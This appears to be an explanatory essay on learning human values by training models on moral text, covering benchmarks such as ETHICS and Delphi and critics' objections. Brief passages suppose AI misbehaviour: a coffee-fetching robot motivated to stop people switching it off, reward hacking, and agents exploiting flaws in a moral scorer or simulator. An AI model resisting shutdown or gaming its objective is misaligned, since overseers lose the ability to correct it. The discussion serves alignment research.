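# Learning human values by imitating human moral text: the case for it and the objections

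## What it means to learn values by imitation

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people value from data, instead of from a specification somebody writes by hand. One source of data is the enormous amount of text people have written about right and wrong, in advice columns, court opinions, novels and forum arguments. A language model trained on this text becomes fairly good at predicting moral judgements, which are people's stated verdicts that an act or a state of affairs is right, wrong, better or worse. Some researchers propose using these predictions as a source of human values for AI systems.

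The idea of value learning predates the models that made it practical. Daniel Dewey proposed it in 2011 in "Learning What to Value", according to LessWrong's *value learning*, a reference entry on a discussion site. Dewey argued that simple reinforcement learning was inadequate because an agent can maximise a particular reward without serving the value behind it. Nate Soares later wrote a technical report on the problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Its abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), already identified open problems with learning from labelled training data.

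Researchers turn to data because nobody has managed to write a specification of human values. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute part of the difficulty to the user, who understands the task only implicitly and so cannot spell it out. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, point to the number of human preferences and the unstated desires among them. A machine that satisfies only the stated preferences repeats the story of King Midas, whose wish was granted literally rather than as he meant it.

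### From moral text to a usable prediction

The proposal has three steps. First, people supply judgements, either in passing, as when forum users vote on whether a poster behaved badly, or for pay, as when annotators read a short scenario and mark it wrong or not wrong. A developer then trains a model to predict the verdict from the description and tests it on descriptions that were not in the training data. Finally, the predictions can be used to advise people who ask, to filter out chatbot replies that most people would condemn, or to score an agent's possible actions so that it avoids those with bad scores. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers all three steps, from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements to predictions that steer agents in text-based games.

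These uses differ in how accurate the model must be. A person can ignore bad advice, but an agent that searches thousands of possible actions for the highest-scoring one will tend to find actions that the model scores too highly. A model that is accurate enough to give advice may therefore not be accurate enough to optimise against.

### How a language model comes to predict a verdict

Training starts with next-word prediction. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text and has no particular tendency to respond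 to anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. In the same way, a base model that receives the first half of a forum thread about a family argument will produce the sort of verdict that people on such forums give.

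A model trained to imitate text learns moral judgement along with everything else in the text, and possibly a good deal of it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had base models label moral scenarios without human labels, using an algorithm that searches for the labels most consistent with one another according to the model's own predictions. Models fine-tuned on these labels did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human labels. The benchmarks measured agreement with people, so the result is evidence about where the models' moral information comes from, but it leaves open whether their judgements are right.

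Fine-tuning on labelled examples continues the training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset. Each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants, and for a language model the loss is usually still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) sets out. For moral judgement, the input is a scenario and the output is a verdict, such as "not wrong" for picking up a penny from the street and "wrong" for taking the cash from a wallet found there. For an assistant, the input is a user's request and the output is a good reply. Both are cases of imitation learning, which trains a system to produce the outputs a human would produce in the same situation. The demonstrator is the person or group whose outputs the system copies.

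Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Lambert divides it into fine-tuning on instructions, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts towards the outputs that score well. To apply it to preferences, developers first have people compare pairs of replies. A separate network called a reward model learns to predict which reply people would prefer, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and the language model then trains against that network's scores. With verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring, for example by running a unit test on the model's code. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement against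 a program.

Current assistants combine imitation with these reward-based methods, so imitation is only one part of how developers make them. Olmo 3 is a model whose developers released every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version spent about 47 days in base-model training and about 9 days in post-training, which included both imitation and reinforcement learning. These durations are a poor guide to each stage's influence, though, because post-training does much to determine how the model treats a user. Anthropic (2026) describes the same order for its Claude models, which go through pretraining on large datasets and then substantial post-training towards the values in a constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning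 among the text used to train Claude Opus 5.

The demonstrator is not always human. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 partly on synthetic examples of reasoning, and Anthropic trains on text that other models generated. An argument about imitating humans applies to such systems only to the extent that the machine-written text resembles what humans would write.

### Seventy annotators out of a hundred

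A small calculation shows what a model of moral judgement learns when it learns well. Suppose that 100 annotators read a description of one act and 70 of them call it wrong. The model must give a single number *p*, its probability that an annotator will call the act wrong. Log loss, the same measure as in next-word prediction, charges −ln *p* for each annotator who answered "wrong" and −ln(1 − *p*) for each one who did not. The average charge over the panel is

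L(*p*) = −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of the average loss is −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*). Setting it to zero gives 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.3*p*, so *p* = 0.7. This is the minimum, because the slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it. The average loss is about 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9, and 1.39 at 0.99. It climbs steeply at high *p* because a confident model incurs a large loss on each of the 30 dissenters. At *p* = 1, the loss is infinite.

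The figure of 0.7 is derived only from how many annotators called the act wrong, so it is a fact about the annotators. If a hundred people from another country or century judged the same description, the best prediction would change to match their answers, even though the act was the same. Quite different panels can also produce the same figure. Thirty people may have misread the scenario, the panel may be split over whether loyalty outweighs honesty, or all hundred may have been unsure and leaned one way or the other. Nor does 0.7 measure how wrong the act is. Nearly everyone will condemn pushing into a queue, and far fewer will condemn a doctor who helps a dying patient to die, but those who do condemn the doctor consider it much more serious. In their view, an agent that simply avoided whatever most people call wrong would rank the two acts in the wrong order.

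What a particular model learns about the 70–30 act also depends on how the developer handles disagreement. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the act is labelled simply "wrong", and the best prediction moves from 0.7 towards 1. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their longer scenarios only where at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% agreed, so that part of their main data would have excluded the act. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared language models with the full spread of human verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched people where consensus was high and did much worse as disagreement grew. A given chatbot's prediction may therefore be far from 0.7, even though log loss favours that value.

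### Copying behaviour, inferring a reward, asking for a preference

Imitation is one of several ways to learn from people. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reward function scores outcomes or actions, and researchers use it to formally represent what someone values. Imitation learning copies the demonstrator's policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses the same behaviour to infer the reward function behind it. Preference learning infers a reward function by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer.

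Three methods of learning from the same person can teach a system different things. A man who has resolved to stop smoking, for example, may still light a cigarette after lunch every day. A system that imitates him accurately will light the cigarette too. Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how his values produce his behaviour, a link researchers call his planner. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the usual assumption, which is that he acts effectively to get what he values. On that assumption, he values the cigarette. If a developer instead asks him to choose between an afternoon with the cigarette and one without, he may well pick the one without, and a reward function learned from that choice will favour abstaining.

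A reward function learned from people's preferences still depends on how many annotators prefer each option. A common method fits the reward function *r* so that the probability of someone preferring A to B equals 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If 70 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The methods also differ in how far they can go beyond the people they learn from. Leike and colleagues observe that following human demonstrations does not typically lead to strongly superhuman performance, because the user has to know roughly what the best behaviour is. They propose learning a reward function from feedback and letting the agent work out how to earn the reward. They assume that, for many tasks, people can evaluate a result more easily than they can produce it. An agent trained this way could find something like Move 37, the move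 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game, but it could also exploit a bug in its simulator because doing so earns a high score.

Learning from moral text falls on both sides of this division. Hendrycks and colleagues present their method as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, because they train a model to predict judgements directly rather than infer a reward function from behaviour. Such a model copies people's policy for judging, which can differ a good deal from their policy for acting. For example, people who condemn lying sometimes lie. But if a developer uses the predicted judgements to score an agent's actions, and trains the agent to score well, those judgements serve as a reward function. Much of the dispute is about whether they are suitable for that use.

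### Three positions and four questions

Supporters of the proposal hold that a model that predicts moral judgements well over a wide enough range of situations can give AI systems human values. Critics hold that such a model copies what people say, including their mistakes, and never identifies what they value. Others defend imitation on the grounds that a system that does only what a human might have done is safe, even if it hasn't learned anyone's values.

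Supporters and critics of learning values by imitation disagree on four questions. Can anyone tell people's mistakes from their values by observing what they do and say? Which human errors do models of moral judgement reproduce? Does any safety guarantee still hold when an action is irreversible, so that the earlier range of outcomes cannot be recovered? And does a model that can predict human values also act on them?

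## The case that predicted moral judgements can supply human values

Supporters of the proposal first point out that moral rules have exceptions. Breaking into a building is wrong, unless a firefighter does it to save someone inside. Coughing is usually acceptable, but not on a stranger. Hendrycks and colleagues, who give both examples, doubt that any list of rules could cover all the ways an AI system might go wrong. The law has the same difficulty and handles it partly with phrases such as "standard of care of a reasonable person", which judges can apply even though they can't be reduced to a checklist.

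People apply their values to particular cases every day and leave a written record of their judgements. A model trained on enough of these cases can learn both the rules and their exceptions without anyone having to state them. Training this way also leaves fewer choices to the developer. Jiang and colleagues, who built the moral prediction system Delphi, argue that learning from many people's views on simple, familiar situations leaves less room for the researchers' own moral commitments than choosing a set of principles would. They accept that it does not remove those commitments entirely.

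A developer can then use the predictions to restrain a system that has some other goal. In the simplest version, an action's score is its ordinary reward minus λ times the predicted probability that people would call the action wrong, where λ sets how heavily the prediction counts. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for waiting in a queue to fetch coffee and 12 for fetching it faster by shoving past the queue. The model predicts a 2% chance that people would call waiting wrong and a 90% chance that they would call shoving wrong. With λ at 5, waiting scores 9.9 and shoving scores 7.5, so the robot waits even though its designers never thought about queues.

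The model can be useful in this way without resolving every moral controversy, as long as it is right about acts on which people mostly agree, such as shoving, stealing and lying. Jiang and colleagues cite work in comparative law, anthropology and psychology that found important similarities between people's moral systems, and this makes them optimistic that a machine could learn what those systems share.

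### Norms from a comic strip

One early test used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has taught manners to American children since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the characters' names can serve as labels. For *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns and trained several classifiers on half of the sentences. On the other half, the best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, correctly identified behaviour as proper or improper 90.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% for twenty human participants.

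Frazier and colleagues wanted to give an agent a prior, a belief about which actions are acceptable, before it starts learning from demonstrations. Demonstrations take time to provide, and an agent that acts while it is still learning may do harm before it has seen enough of them. They are also a poor way to teach restraint, since it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something.

A prior is only useful if it carries over to new situations, so they also tested the classifiers on plot points from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers. BERT got 74.1% right without further training. This is less impressive than it sounds, because another network, trained on *Plotto* itself, got 73.7% right with a correlation of only 0.06 between its predictions and the correct labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT's correlation was 0.34. On summaries of science fiction stories, the best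 classifier reached 73.1% accuracy and a correlation of 0.43. After some training on the new material, the best accuracies rose to 83.8% for *Plotto* and 87.4% for science fiction. The classifiers had learned something from the comic strip about behaviour in other stories, but they needed labelled examples from those stories to become reliable.

### The ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Their ETHICS dataset, released in 2020, has over 130,000 examples in five areas, four of which come from traditions in moral philosophy. They covered several traditions because people disagree about which is correct, and building machine ethics on only one would have been arbitrary.

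- Justice has about 27,000 examples. The model decides whether someone has given a reasonable ground for treating a person differently, or whether a claim of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" is reasonable.
- Virtue ethics has almost 40,000. The model reads about a man who holds a lift door for someone running towards it, and decides whether a trait such as "polite" or "fearful" fits him.
- Deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, has around 25,000. One character asks another to walk the dog. "The dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse, and "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not. Other examples concern the duties that go with a role, such as a teacher's.
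- Utilitarianism has about 23,000 pairs of scenarios, which the model ranks by how pleasant they are for the person in them.
- Commonsense morality has about 21,000 scenarios, roughly half of them short and half taken from a Reddit forum. The model decides whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they did.

Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers relabelled them. For justice, deontology and the short commonsense scenarios, the researchers kept an example only if at least four of five workers agreed. They kept a character trait only if all three of its labellers agreed. For utilitarianism, seven workers ranked each set again, and the researchers kept a set if a majority agreed with every comparison between neighbouring scenarios. They avoided asking for scenarios about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

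This filtering gives each question a clear answer, so a high score is evidence only about uncontroversial cases. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 forum posts on which voters had split nearly evenly, and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about the clear cases. They measured the chance that a model would be more uncertain about a randomly chosen contested post than about a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would give 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. An agent that relies on predicted verdicts needs to detect when people disagree, which the models of 2020 mostly could not do.

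### Learning a utility function from comparisons

The utilitarianism task comes closest to value learning in the formal sense, because the model learns a utility function, U, that gives every scenario a number. Nobody tells it what the numbers should be. Workers say only which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and a good utility function gives that scenario the higher number. If *s*₁ is the more pleasant scenario and *s*₂ the less pleasant one, the loss is

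−log σ(U(*s*₁) − U(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

This applies log loss to the same formula that developers use to fit rewards to preferences, with σ giving the probability that people prefer *s*₁. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives both scenarios the same utility, 0.13 if it puts *s*₁ ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it puts *s*₁ behind by 2. Training corrects mistakes more strongly because it raises U(*s*₁) and lowers U(*s*₂) in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.88 when the model has the order wrong by 2 and 0.12 when it has the order right by 2.

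The loss depends only on differences between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility doesn't change it. The comparisons determine which of two scenarios is better, but they contain little information about how much better it is. Each pair in the filtered data has a single verdict, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, however slight the workers' preference was. Knowing which outcome is better is enough for an agent choosing between outcomes that are certain, but an agent deciding whether to risk a disaster for a small improvement also needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is.

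Hendrycks and colleagues tested a trained utility function on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a train from three people towards one. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and leaving it alone scored −7.9, so the model ranked saving the three higher. Its utilities could also change with the wording of a scenario even when the facts stayed the same.

### Why its creators call this value learning

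Earlier systems learned human preferences for narrow purposes, such as recommending films or training a simulated robot to do a backflip. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a language model can learn a far broader set of preferences, which transfer between situations, because it already represents much of the world those preferences concern. For example, a model that already represents the facts that fire gives off heat and that heat fades with distance can more easily learn when a fire is pleasant and when it is painful.

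Some proponents hope that a robust model of human values could eventually protect against two dangers. One is reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but defeats its purpose. The other is that a system develops harmful intermediate goals. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. If it also predicted that people would disapprove of its resistance, it could count that disapproval against the plan.

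This was an ambition for later models. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the dataset as a way to measure ethical knowledge, and consider it too small to teach a model ethical knowledge it lacks.

### The scores in 2020 and since

The best model of 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the normal test and 47.9% on a harder one. To make the harder test, the researchers ran two small language models on the candidate questions and kept the ones the models did worst on. This removed many questions that a model could answer from superficial cues in the wording.

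The averages understate how often the model was right about a single question. In justice, deontology and virtue ethics, the examples come in groups, and a group counts as correct only if the model classifies every example in it correctly. Random guessing therefore scores about 6% on justice and averages 24.2% over the five areas. ALBERT's 59.9% on groups of four justice questions would correspond to about 88% on individual questions if its errors were independent. GPT-3, though much larger, was given only a few dozen examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, and it averaged 39.3% on the normal test.

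Later models do much better. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each area, whose answers depended more on moral considerations than on factual plausibility or word matching. Three people relabelled each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority on 88.9% of the items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

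The models probably performed close to the level of a typical human annotator, and may have been slightly worse. The human annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, but that figure compares pairs of individuals, while the models' figures compare each model with a majority, which is easier to agree with. If every item had three votes, pairwise agreement of 88.1% would mean that the average annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time. That number is somewhat inflated, because each annotator's own vote helps to form the majority.

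People and models also gave different reasons for their verdicts. When they called a commonsense act wrong, they picked the principles it violated from a list of ten. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in their choices averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The gap is modest because people don't agree much about reasons either, but Machidon and colleagues point out that a model with different reasons may generalise differently to new cases.

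Scores depend on the language too. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS that keeps the strict scoring by groups. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored above 90% on its commonsense morality and utilitarianism tests but only 44.5% on virtue ethics. The table below compares these results, in percent. In the last column, every item is scored separately, so the figures for justice, deontology and virtue ethics are not directly comparable with those in the other columns.

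| Area | ALBERT-xxlarge, normal / hard test (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-4o in Japanese (*JETHICS*) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 items (Machidon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 85.1 / 59.0 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 81.9 / 67.4 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
| Justice | 59.9 / 38.2 | 72.8 (desert), 53.2 (impartiality) | 82.0 |
| Deontology | 64.1 / 37.2 | 53.2 (requests), 87.6 (roles) | 93.9 |
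| Virtue ethics | 64.1 / 37.8 | 44.5 | 86.0 |

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models to see whether differences in scores between languages come from translation, or from Americans having supplied most of the original verdicts. One of its benchmarks, UniMoral, uses verdicts from native speakers of each language, so nothing was translated and models were judged against each community's own verdicts. Models still scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect. The claim that models predict common moral verdicts well is much better supported for English speakers than for speakers of other languages.

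Another worry is that newer models may have been trained on the questions and answers in ETHICS, which has been public since 2020. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 model responses to training data and found that only about 3% of the text overlapped word for word. This counts against the models reproducing memorized moral arguments, although a model could have learned an answer without repeating its source. Machidon and colleagues collected new labels but kept the original scenarios, so their work does not remove the worry either.

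### Delphi

Delphi is the most thorough attempt to build a working system on this approach. Its designers, Jiang and colleagues, took the underlying idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover the principles behind people's moral judgements by presenting many cases to many people and analysing their answers. Rawls never did this, but Jiang and colleagues think it can be done with crowdsourcing and neural networks.

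Their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines four existing collections, including the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS. The largest source, Social Chemistry, contains rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The researchers reversed many of these to make false statements, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to agree with the originals and reject the reversals. This part of the data has about 478,000 statements. Another 1.2 million examples each pair a situation with a short verdict, such as "it's rude", and a label of good, bad or discretionary.

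Delphi started as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. In an earlier project, some of Delphi's creators had trained it on questions about everyday common sense, which moral judgements often require. For example, understanding why a child shouldn't touch a socket with a coin requires knowledge of electricity. Jiang and colleagues then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about three days.

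Delphi's verdicts agreed with crowdworkers' on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. GPT-3 reached 60.2%, or 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 reached 79.5% without examples. Delphi had been trained on the same kind of question in the same format, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of that training than of how much morality GPT-4 had absorbed. With a thousandth of the training data, Delphi still reached 86.9%, which suggests that the model had much of what it needed before the moral training began.

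The test of generalisation is more informative, because the researchers wrote 259 situations for it by adding context to simple acts. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labels ignoring a friend's phone call rude, but not ignoring a call from one's boss outside working hours. When added context made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's judgements always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases they moved by the right amount. A system that had only memorised which verbs are bad could not produce these results.

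Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to steer a story generator. The generator proposed several next sentences and Delphi selected the most morally positive one. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for care, fairness and similar qualities than stories from the strongest alternatives, and found the writing no worse. After training on just 100 further examples, Delphi beat the best competing system at detecting hate speech on two benchmarks, by 4.05% and 5.81%. Other researchers have used it to make chatbots safer. In all of these uses, Delphi picks from a short list or labels existing text, so they don't test whether its judgements remain reliable when an agent searches widely for whatever scores best.

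Delphi's creators acknowledge its limits. The people who supplied its judgements were mostly educated, white Americans, and the system wrongly called it normal to eat with the left hand in India. The researchers tested for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups and asking whether, for example, poor people have the right to own property. Delphi denied a right in 1.3% of about 8,000 cases, most often for poor people and people from regions in conflict. When the researchers asked whether people *should* have the right, the rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have described how the world treats these groups. Independent researchers found further errors, and some critics objected to the whole project.

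Rawls anticipated that popular judgements would contain shared prejudices, and later argued that moral theory should "work from both ends", correcting judgements with principles and principles with judgements. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi along these lines. It splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part and on several paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten explicit rules such as "do not kill". It then discards verdicts that contradict the rest and takes a majority vote. The hybrid did 3.7% better on morally charged questions that had caused errors in the original, and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. By adding rules that somebody had to choose, Jiang and colleagues conceded that prediction alone was not enough. They also say Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on anyone's daily decisions.

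### Moral judgements without human labels

Delphi's designers concluded that language models need explicit moral teaching. The 2026 experiments on base models by Alizadeh and colleagues, which used no human labels, suggest otherwise. Their algorithm starts with random labels on a few scenarios, then proposes more labels one at a time. It scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from the rest, with a penalty for contradictions such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck.

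On 2,024 Norm Bank statements, the resulting labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of them, had scored barely above chance when the researchers simply asked it for answers. The gains on ETHICS were uneven. With Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarianism. The method finds the consistent way of sorting the scenarios that is most natural for the model, which closely matches human judgements of everyday wrongs but often differs from human comparisons of well-being.

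Alizadeh and colleagues then used the labels to train a reward model, and trained a chatbot against it. The chatbot beat one trained with human labels in 71.7% of direct comparisons. But the reward model was right about only 71% to 75% of unseen Norm Bank examples. A system that optimises hard against such a reward will have many mistakes to exploit, even if it wins comparisons with another chatbot.

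Language models also appear to pick up moral information early in training. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Reblitz-Richardson, which trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of OLMo-2, an open model. The classifiers could distinguish moral from neutral content at the model's first layer, and their accuracy stopped improving early in pretraining. This supports the case only a little, because recognising that a sentence concerns morality is much easier than judging the act it describes.

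A stronger argument for starting with a language model is that it could make learning a particular person's values safer. A robot penalised for stealing candy should infer that worse thefts are also forbidden, without having to try them. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with agents that repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on people's moral rating of it. Each agent used a fixed measure of how similar the actions were, each taken from a different language model. The more closely this measure matched people's similarity judgements, the faster the agent learned the ratings and the fewer immoral actions it took while learning. The actions were sentences drawn from a list of 50, so no agent had to recognise theft in an unfamiliar setting.

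### People's ratings of moral advice

Benchmarks score short verdicts, but a person with a moral problem usually wants advice and reasons. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, ran two studies of how Americans rate moral explanations and advice from AI. In the first, participants rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. The second compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and gave GPT-4o higher marks than Appiah on every measure except nuance, where there was no significant difference.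 Dillion and colleagues describe the advantage as slight.

The preprint claims that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings support only the narrower claim that people without special training find the model's advice at least as good as an expert's. Such people may not reliably recognise the best answer to a hard dilemma, which is partly why they consult ethicists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings call for caution because the questions in Appiah's column are so difficult.

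Readers may also be responding to the prose. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them, and the participants rated GPT-4's higher than people's. A reply to that study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, set GPT-4 a harder test by comparing its advice with Appiah's, with ethics experts among the judges. Appiah's columns also have a distinctive style, and Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that the team gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing so that the two sets of answers would read alike. This is a sensible precaution for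 any study meant to measure the quality of advice rather than how well it reads.

### How far the evidence goes

Taken at face value, these results show that language models can accurately predict common verdicts on clear cases, at least in English. In 2020 this was an open question, and many people thought machines would lack moral common sense. This ability is already enough for modest uses, such as filtering out replies that nearly everyone would condemn or choosing the kinder of two sentences.

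To supply an AI system with human values, the predictions would also have to be accurate when people disagree, when the situation is new, and when a capable agent is searching for actions that the model wrongly approves of. The agent would also have to act on the predictions. Supporters can reasonably expect better models to help with disagreement, since a model can learn to predict a split verdict as well as a unanimous one. But even a perfect prediction of what people will say about an act is useful only to the extent that their statements reflect their values.

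## The case that imitation copies what people say and not what they value

Critics of the proposal argue that people's moral statements are a poor substitute for their values, because many things besides values affect what people say. Their argument has four steps.

1. A moral sentence, such as "she was wrong to leave him", is an output of human cognition.
2. That output depends on the speaker's values, but also on the speaker's factual beliefs, attention, audience, wish to look good, and mistakes.
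3. A model that predicts such sentences perfectly has learned the whole mixture.
4. Using the model as a moral standard therefore treats every ingredient of the mixture as a value.

Suppose that 100 parents all want their children to be healthy, but 80 of them believe that water makes a fever worse. Asked whether it is wrong to give a feverish child a drink, those 80 will say yes, and a perfect model of the parents' answers will predict 0.8. A household robot whose penalty is five times that prediction loses 4 points for fetching the child a glass of water, so it may well leave the child thirsty. The model has correctly predicted what the parents say, but the robot is working against the health that all 100 of them want for their children.

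The first step is hard to dispute. Even a philosopher who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks will accept that human minds produce the sentences about them.

Some experiments support the second step. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) note in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, that people in one study resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them as text than when they acted them out in virtual reality. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) collect similar findings, including two tendencies that few people would list among their values. People judge others' conduct more harshly when they dislike the outcome, and people who cheat tend to forget moral rules afterwards.

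The third step could be about the model's predictions or about its internal representations. The predictions certainly reflect the mixture, but the model may still represent the ingredients separately. To predict how the parents' verdicts would change once a doctor told them that the water was safe, it would need to represent both what they believe and what they care about. People often correct one another's facts in written arguments, so the model has plenty of text from which to learn the difference. It is unclear how far it could get without further assumptions, because there is a proof that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's values from their errors.

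The fourth step follows if a developer uses the model's raw predictions to score an agent's actions. It doesn't follow when someone consults the model to find out what the neighbours will object to, because that person can treat the prediction as only a fact about the neighbours.

### What a perfect imitator of 1837 would write

In February 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good". The Senate was debating petitions to abolish slavery in the capital, and Calhoun held people in slavery. He argued, in part, that masters looked after old and sick slaves and that these slaves lived better than paupers in European poorhouses.

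The speech appeals to a value that most people still hold, concern for the old and the sick. It also contains a false picture of slaves' lives and an argument suited to that day's debate, and it reflects the interests of a man who lived off slave labour. A model that imitated Calhoun perfectly would reproduce all of this, and its training loss would not distinguish that value from the rest.

A perfect imitator of everything printed in 1837 would defend slavery when given the opening of a planter's speech and condemn it when given the opening of an abolitionist pamphlet. A developer who wanted a single verdict would have to choose between these positions or average them. Enslaved people's views would barely affect the average, since several states had made it a crime to teach them to read.

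Some language models can now roughly imitate writers from past periods. Researchers train them from scratch because prompting a modern model to write like someone from the past does not give convincing results, according to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, including parliamentary debates and criminal trials. Nearly 98% of the text came from a single collection of digitised library books, so the model learned mostly from people who could get a book published. The effect is visible in Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931. In the newsletter *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian asked 70 copies of Talkie about their profession, age and home. They overwhelmingly answered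 as men, many of them in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and "Gentleman".

These models reproduce their periods' prejudices too. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. One model continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office. A larger model continued a neutral opening for a news item with a birth notice. The paper treats the prejudice as evidence that the model has learned its target distribution, and argues that suppressing it would make the model less useful to historians. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 that likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. Historians want this fidelity, but a developer looking for a moral standard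 would get the sources' prejudices, as the critics warn.

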